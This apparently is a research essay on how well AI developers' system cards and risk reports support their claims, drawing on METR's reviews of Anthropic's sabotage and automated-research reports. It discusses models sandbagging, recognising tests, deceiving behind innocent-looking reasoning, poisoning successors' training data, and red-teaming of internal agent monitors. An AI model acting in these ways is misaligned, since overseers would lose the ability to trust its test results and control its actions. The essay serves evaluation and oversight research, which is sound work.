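Each criterion is worth one point, or half a point if the report meets only a stated minimum. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. The information has to be in the report itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence in one place. A company gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

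In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from that spring. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report printed an example question, described the elicitation in full, or specified what results would have overturned its conclusion.

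Those totals combine the best of all three reports, and each individual test scored lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. The counts for the best-described tests in the Opus 4 and Gemini reports were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19.

These scores are partly a matter of judgement. Two authors scored most of the tests separately, and all three then settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. The companies could not have followed the standard, because it did not exist when they wrote their reports. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and some other developers had published too little to compare. The researchers had the impression that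 reporting had become more detailed over time, so the 2026 cards may well score better.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) provide broader but less detailed figures for 2026 in *Evaluation Cards*, a different proposal from the similarly named *EvalCards*. They collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether the record included the minimum needed to rerun the test: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For agent benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits.

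At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of the combinations, and the two extra items were missing for every agent benchmark. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both developers and outsiders had published results, the outsiders' entries filled 16.6% of the basic fields on average, while the developers' filled 0.0%. Such details can greatly affect how capable a model appears. If a tester sets the limit on answer length too low, a capable model may run out of room before it finishes and look harmless.

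These figures are at best a rough guide to system cards. The collection draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so it may lack a setting that a company mentions only in the text of a card. It also covers benchmarks of every kind. Its most useful finding for the substitution claim is probably that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold ignores chance variation, and a disagreement doesn't show which result was wrong, but disagreement this frequent makes it hard to be confident in a single published score.

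### How much readers learn about the testers

A score also depends on who ran the test and what they could use. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. It scored each report on nine items, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The overall average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on admitting limitations (1.30) and lowest on "integrity" (0.15), which covers how the testers were selected, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest.

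Only three of the 20 reports covered integrity, and those three mostly described the people hired as a human comparison group, not the core evaluation team. Seven specified the testers' access and resources, such as the level of model access, computing power or time. Twelve described the testers' expertise, but only three gave background that would help a reader judge possible bias.

Seven of the reports came from outside bodies, namely METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. Splitting the published scores by author gives these averages for the six points that concern the conduct of the evaluation:

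| Subject | All 20 reports | 13 by developers | 7 by outside bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and goal of the test | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Method | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Review and corrections | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Identity of the testers | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0 |

The outside bodies scored zero on integrity, although independence is the main reason to consult them. They scored zero because their reports didn't address conflicts of interest, not because they were found to have any. The sample is small and predates METR's longer reviews. The low scores for access still matter because, as Casper and colleagues argued, nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what the auditors had access to.

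These omissions are among the easiest to fix, since a paragraph would supply most of the missing information, but few rules require or recommend including it. Staufer and colleagues also read 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and only two on access and resources.

### Subjects that companies avoid

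The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores whole companies, rather than individual reports, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third and latest edition, rated 13 companies. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36.

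The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and left nine unchanged. Seven companies prepared their own submissions, down from 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score considerably higher. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also advises caution about the comparison.

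The index's findings on evaluation match those from the narrower studies. Most companies tested their flagship models extensively but described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. The effect of this overlap depends on what the test measures. A model that has already seen the questions in a biology test will look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But a model that has seen the questions in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests may look safer than it is.

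According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney, at the bottom of the table, shared no information about their models' risks or their steps to reduce them. On these subjects, reviewers therefore had no company documentation that could substitute for independent evaluation access.

A similar problem affects AI agents, products that let a model act with some independence, such as by operating a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 prominent agents. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had safety evaluations of their own. Nearly all of the 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a system card often exists for the underlying model. But a card that describes how the model behaves in a chat window may be a poor guide to how it behaves with access to a browser and someone's email account.

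Studies of this kind can also overstate what is missing. For the six companies that did not submit their own information, Wan and colleagues searched public sources and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information the human team had found on 8. After all 13 companies had seen their draft scores and replied, the average score rose by almost 10 points. Some of the information that companies seemed to be withholding was therefore hard to find, or was something they were willing to provide when asked. Reviewers should probably give a company the chance to show where information appears before claiming that its document omits it.

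Some omissions are deliberate. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) scored 186 developers' release reports and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties, on seven subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 to 3, the developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and the third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because a third-party paper is in the sample because it evaluates one of these subjects, while a release report gets a zero for each one it skips.

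Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported in detail on bias in its earlier models but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest. Since these companies once published such information, a lack of suitable methods can't fully explain the decline. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers, and one said of environmental reporting that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Others blamed a shortage of staff and of good ways to measure privacy or labour conditions. This mix of reasons is part of why a reader can't safely interpret an omission.

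This study also provides good evidence for the value of documents. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, often more thoroughly than the developer does, but they can't find out by querying it how many people the company paid to screen disturbing training material, or on what terms. Only the company can disclose that, and just 8% of the release reports included any information about it.

### Results without an argument

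A report may contain plenty of results without explaining why they support its conclusion. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, looked for this problem in the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His conclusion is the title of his piece, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

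His first example is the biology section of OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not yet reached that threshold. It reported results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results left o3 below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

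OpenAI published four results that seemed to point towards danger, but it concluded otherwise without showing readers why. It may have had a good reason. Scoring as well as an expert on written questions doesn't guarantee that a model can guide a beginner through weeks of failed laboratory work, and a company could reasonably take that into account. If that was OpenAI's reasoning, it needed to be in the report.

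Reed and colleagues' later comparison supports the criticism, because none of the three reports they scored stated clearly what would have changed its conclusion. They are more sympathetic about the cause, suggesting that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it hard to set a decisive score in advance. They propose that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which could be revised later. They also give Anthropic some credit for printing a threshold for each benchmark. Stein-Perlman is less impressed. He writes that Anthropic mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on, and he calls two of the thresholds absurd.

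In 2026, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argued that alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards make them appear. These assessments are the parts of a card that judge whether a model behaves as its developer intended. A card could easily add the comparison with the bare transcript that Karvonen and colleagues found missing from most of Anthropic's case studies, but it would be much harder to show in writing that a well-behaved model had not simply recognised the test.

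### What a better document would fix

These studies found two kinds of gaps in published reports, with different implications for whether documentation can substitute for independent evaluation access. A company can fill some gaps by writing down what it or someone else already knows. Others would remain even in a well-written report, because the test was weak or because readers cannot check the description.

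Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of the first sort. It compared the model's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, which required no access to the model. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. One comparison favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the added scores would have shown readers that Gemini was about as good as an expert, as well as better than its predecessors.

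Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. One sample question with the pathogen's name removed would have made this much clearer. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of its criteria.

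The number of attempts is a less obvious case. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try. If the tester allows k tries and counts any success, the expected score on that task is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task scores 10% if it gets one try, and 65% if it gets ten and needs at least one success. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Both scores are correct under their own rules. If a company publishes the success rate for each task and the number of runs, readers can estimate the score under the rule they think is more realistic.

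Better documentation could only partly fix the virology result in OpenAI's o3 report. OpenAI disclosed that it used a multiple-choice version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report could have warned that the easier version might be too easy to separate the two models, but getting the second pair of scores required running the harder test. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

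The effect of weak elicitation is even harder to judge from documents. Stein-Perlman describes hacking tests on which Meta's model did poorly until other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, which raised the score on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%. He doesn't think the model was dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was probably right, but the low scores were not good evidence for it. A complete description of Meta's method might have made an expert suspicious, but the expert could not have worked out from it whether the true score was 10% or 100%.

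Stein-Perlman gives a similar example from Anthropic's results on part of a research engineering test. Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, while METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples of poor elicitation selectively, because the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples establish that large errors happen, but not how often.

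Even with a full account of a well-designed test, readers must trust that the testers did what the report describes. STREAM addresses this by letting a company withhold a sensitive detail and still get credit if it shows the detail to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about it. Reed and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for elicitation methods that could help attackers or competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could also give evaluators the full transcripts of internal tests, with hazardous passages removed, so that they can verify the results and spot faulty methods. Both proposals improve the published document by letting someone see more than it contains, which considerably strengthens the case for access.

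### A comparison with antidepressant trials

To learn how misleading a report's omissions are, someone has to compare it with the full record, because scoring the report for missing items can't show this. In a well-known example from medicine, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale.

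The FDA's files contained 74 trials. Its reviewers had judged 38 of them positive, and drug companies and researchers published all but one of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect looked about a third larger in the journals than it was, although each drug still did better than a placebo when Turner's team combined all the trials of that drug.

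This supports the worries that system cards may omit unwelcome results and may present the results they include too favourably. It also suggests that outsiders can hardly detect either problem from the published articles alone. Readers of the 51 published trials, for example, could not have worked out that there were 23 more.

The comparison with drug trials is not a sound basis for estimating how much AI developers leave out. Turner's team could measure the distortion because drug companies had to register their trials with the FDA in advance and submit the results when seeking approval. AI has little comparable registration or reporting. For example, the collection behind *Evaluation Cards* links none of its 635 benchmarks to a preregistered plan. Developers also publish some unfavorable results, including those Stein-Perlman used to criticize them.

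Drug companies also have a reason to test properly that AI developers usually lack. A drug company has to show that its product works, and a small or careless trial will often fail to show it. An AI developer usually hopes to report that a dangerous capability is absent, and a careless test makes that result more likely. Readers of AI test reports are worse off as a result. Turner's team could correct the published record by adding the missing trials, but a complete file of a developer's tests might only add more tests that were too weak to detect a dangerous capability.

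## Reviews that checked a published report against unpublished evidence

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews that are the closest frontier AI equivalent to Turner's comparison of journal articles with the regulator's files. All five are listed in METR's *Updates* (2026). Each covers a risk report by Anthropic, or one section of a report. METR had either an internal version of the text or other nonpublic evidence, and it judged both the company's conclusion and the argument for it. Each review is therefore a rough test of the substitution claim, since one can ask whether somebody with only the public text would have reached the same verdict.

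### Two reports that mostly held up

Anthropic released the first of these reports in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). The report assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

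METR saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team whose job is to find fault with such arguments, sample data from the alignment tests in the Claude 4 system card, and the evidence used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also answered follow-up questions in writing and on calls.

METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It found the evidence for the most important parts of the report rigorous enough to support the conclusion. Its main objection was that a model might learn in training to pursue a bad goal without putting it into words, so reading the model's reasoning would not reveal it. An attentive outsider could have raised this objection from the public text, but METR took the possibility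 more seriously because of unpublished answers about how Anthropic had trained the model.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had removed from the report. It considered how much was cut, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the cuts were fair given the public's interest in knowing, and whether any of them affected METR's own disagreements with the report. The cuts were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They covered technical details of training and data filtering, differences between models, and the state of internal research. METR thought they were justified on balance.

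Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. Its evidence included an estimate of "effective compute", the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic left the figures out of the public version, but on METR's recommendation it added a note that it had shared the estimate, along with some details of how the two Opus models differed. METR could follow the argument about Opus 4 from the report, but it accepted the argument about Opus 4.1 because of redacted information. Public readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment about Opus 4.1, and METR could not directly verify the compute estimates.

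The review also shaped the published report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop understates how many Anthropic had addressed. A report that no outsider had questioned would probably have been less reliable.

In March 2026, METR reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but with more reservations. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted copy of its report and other materials. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, because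 a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more of the same kind.

METR was confident in the March conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. Readers of the public report had that evidence too, which is a point in favour of relying on published documents when a model is already in use. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would not have had that evidence.

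### The survey of sixteen employees

The next review was much more critical of the published document. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. It believed that the model could not fully automate research in the relevant fields, using AI research as an early indicator for the others, and that this was enough to call the risk low for the time being. Most of its tests of autonomous ability could no longer support the claim that the model lacked this capability, because the models scored too close to the maximum. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

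The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic summarised the answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

The public documents already gave some reason to doubt that sentence. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that five participants, nearly a third of the sample, first gave an answer implying a higher risk. The company contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It asked only these five to think again, so anyone who had misread the question in the other direction kept their answer. METR had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed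 anyone hard, but it noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

Sixteen is also a small number. Suppose that every participant had chosen the lowest answer from the start and that they were a random sample of a large research staff. If a share p of the staff would have chosen a higher answer, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − p)¹⁶

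which is still 5% when p is 17%. About one researcher in six could therefore have disagreed without the survey finding a single one.

A careful reader could have found larger problems in the argument itself. A model that can't fully automate research may still speed it up enormously. METR imagined a company where AI does all the engineering, runs all the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the overall direction. Such a model would not have automated research by Anthropic's test, but it could still cause the rapid progress that Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic also didn't explain why AI research would be the first field at risk, ahead of weapons research, for example. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affected their work, because of its earlier trials with software developers.

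METR got the survey questions through its correspondence with Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 49%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence about them. The survey result therefore seems too weak to support a claim that the risk was very low. The wording may also have pushed people towards the lowest answer. Anthropic had introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and had put the crucial question under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

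Anthropic also told METR that one of the five people it contacted had never directly said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing reply as a no. METR called the published sentence inaccurate, saying that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. One reply out of sixteen makes little difference to the odds, but the sentence summarised Anthropic's main evidence, and nobody could have found the mistake by reading it.

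| Objection | METR's grade | Where the evidence for it was |
|---|---|---|
| AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully | Significant | Public documents |
| No argument that AI research is the right early indicator | Significant | Public documents |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their own work | Significant | Public documents and METR's earlier research |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Public documents |
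| Following up may have biased the answers | Minor | System card |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50% | Significant | Correspondence |
| A missing reply counted as a no | Significant | Correspondence |
| The survey's title and wording invited low answers | Minor | Correspondence |
| The report left out that the improvements were to be "modest" | Minor | Correspondence |

A reader with only the public documents could therefore have raised three of the five significant objections, which is a fairly good result for documentation. That reader might well have concluded, as METR did, that Anthropic had not made its case, but would have had to guess at the answer options and would have believed the count.

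METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had also tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any field of research relevant to the risk.

The correspondence had also strengthened Anthropic's case in some respects. The company described how its staff used the model, gave some benchmark results and supplied examples of the model's mistakes. METR called this meaningful extra evidence that the risk was lower, and found the report's summaries generally consistent with it. Even with the public report and these private answers, METR wanted the external evidence before it would call the risk very low. Part of that evidence was experience that nobody has before a model's release, and outsiders might never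 get it for a model that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic could have avoided much of this without giving anyone access. METR suggested either adding an answer such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage. It also suggested asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, reporting how long each participant had used the model, and tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power. METR also published an updated review, expecting Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest", but it kept all its other objections.

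### A report written close to a threshold

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave critics more detail to examine. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, most with a stated likelihood. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. The report disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Nobody could have discovered Model 2 by testing the company's public products.

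According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report addresses three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the sections on the first two, with very different access to each.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Of the five reviews, theirs came closest to only reading a document. Zvi Mowshowitz says in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

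To review the section on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Its threshold for automated research depends partly on a sustained doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

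METR found a serious problem only in the review where it had more access. But the two reviews covered different questions, and the question about acceleration depends much more on internal data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of access. A deeper review of the misalignment section might have found nothing new.

The dates also complicate METR's finding. Anthropic's report, published on August 14, covers events only up to July 15. METR gathered its evidence over about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). During that time, Anthropic finished training two more models, which it called Model 3 and Model 4 when dealing with METR (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October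 2026* (2026) separately found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that measurement is for October, so it can't by itself refute a statement about July.

METR allowed for this by judging the threshold as of July, and "plausible" is a cautious word. Even so, a change of pace is easier to recognise afterwards. METR had up to three months of results that Anthropic did not yet have when it wrote its report, so METR's view of the threshold may partly reflect hindsight rather than an omission by the company. Anthropic's own estimates were also changing. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's findings.

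A reader could have worked out from the August report alone that Anthropic was somewhere near the threshold, but not how near, since "significantly faster" and "not yet twice as fast" leave a fairly narrow range. Mowshowitz points out that the public models are consistent with a single jump in capability, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. He thinks that account no longer works once the unreleased models are included, and only the company can supply their scores. Even with those scores, both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

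In October 2025, Opus 4 was so far from being able to carry out a complicated sabotage plan that errors in the argument hardly mattered. But by the summer of 2026, a moderate error in the estimated speed-up could change the conclusion about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Both cases fit the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion that lighter checks may be enough for models far from a threshold, although someone has to know how far away a model is before relying on that suggestion.

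### Written answers that make a test easier to interpret

Even a reviewer who can test the model needs some written statements from its developer, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 shows. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning during the tests, partly to find out whether the model was deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this monitoring caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming for strategic reasons.

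That conclusion depends on how the company trained the model. If a developer has penalised a model for mentioning deception in its reasoning, the reasoning may look innocent even when the model is deceiving, and a reviewer can't tell from the transcripts whether the model was trained this way. METR therefore asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

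METR put a similar checklist to Anthropic for the pilot sabotage review and published the questions. Among other things, it asked the company to confirm that:

- it had not trained or modified the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant dangerous capability
- it had not directly trained the model's written reasoning to please human readers, or penalised it for mentioning deception or other misbehaviour
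- the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next
- nobody had seen the model play dumb in tests at any stage of training, and the company had run monitoring that should have caught it
- METR's access was good enough to draw out performance comparable to the best that the company had seen internally.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much an answer can be worth. Suppose that a model which underperforms on purpose produces innocent-looking reasoning 10% of the time if nobody has trained the reasoning, and 90% of the time if somebody has. A reviewer who has no idea which is true, and gives each a probability of one half, should expect innocent-looking reasoning from

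0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%

of such models. If the developer's assurance lowers the probability of that kind of training to 10%, the figure becomes

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

Given the assurance, clean transcripts are much better evidence that the model is doing its best. The assurance is worth little to somebody who has no transcripts or test results to interpret. A false assurance does harm, because the reviewer will trust transcripts they shouldn't.

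Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer looks more like a mistake than an attempt to mislead, since Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself. But without METR's follow-up question, the published report would have relied on that answer.

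METR also tried to catch wrong answers by asking Anthropic to let employees see the completed checklist, so that they could object to anything they knew was wrong. It asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring, but one interview provides little evidence about parts of the company where that person did not work.

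### One company and mostly one reviewer

METR agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low. This is limited evidence that Anthropic's documents are reliable, because a company that wrote "low" in every report without doing any analysis would have matched METR's verdicts just as well. METR's objections to particular claims are more informative. Five reviews is also a small sample. By the same arithmetic as for the survey, if METR would disagree with a share p of such reports, the chance of five agreements in a row is (1 − p)⁵, which is still 5% when p is 45%. The five reviews are even less informative than this calculation suggests, because they concern successive models from one company and the same reviewer assessed them all.

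The reviews are also not a random sample. All five reviews of a company's own risk report concern Anthropic, which agreed to each of them and could have vetoed publication of at least the May and October 2026 reviews. METR has worked with other developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, which joined Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but that exercise assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. An AI developer that expected a bad review could decline to have one, unlike a drug company seeking approval, and some developers publish too little for anyone to review.

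METR has not checked much of the reports' content in this way. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 report, and it says it lacks expertise in those fields and in hacking. Companies redact most readily in these areas, so the reviews are a weak guide to whether a published summary there would match the unpublished evidence.

METR's relationship with the companies also affects how much its agreement should count. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News. But companies do give it access and free use of their models, some of which it uses for other research, and it can repeat this work only if they keep inviting it back. There is little sign that this softened the May review, in which METR told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. A second reviewer with different methods would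 still be useful, if only because METR may have overlooked the same things each time.

The reviews also mostly compare one set of company material with another. METR learned that the survey summary was wrong when Anthropic told it about the missing reply, but it could not have found a false entry in the company's records by reading them. Testing the systems can reveal problems that the company doesn't know about. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found several new vulnerabilities.

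## Independent findings that reach the public only as summaries

Even when an independent reviewer sees a great deal inside a company, everyone else learns the findings from a document the reviewer writes. Because the developer doesn't write it, this document avoids one of the main objections to a system card, but the company may still be able to cut passages, limit the questions or stop publication. One team's access can benefit thousands of people who will never have their own if enough detail is published, but with too little, readers have to trust the reviewer much as they would otherwise have had to trust the developer.

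### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. It is a good test because METR had deep access. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, and whether anything would soon slow progress down.

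Anthropic supplied most of what METR asked for. The list that Mowshowitz quotes from METR's report includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of training compute, headcount and gains in the efficiency of algorithms
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them, and counts of the code they produced
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own
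- about 15 interviews with key staff.

The interviews covered a wide range of topics but left out particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data for the same reason. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on the results. METR believed nobody at the company knew more about measuring this acceleration. The researchers' help was clearly valuable, but it means Anthropic's staff did part of the analysis in an assessment of Anthropic.

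METR concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This is a rough estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. The acceleration is the ratio of two growth rates:

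acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the ratio would be 1.9. METR's estimate from the real data is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

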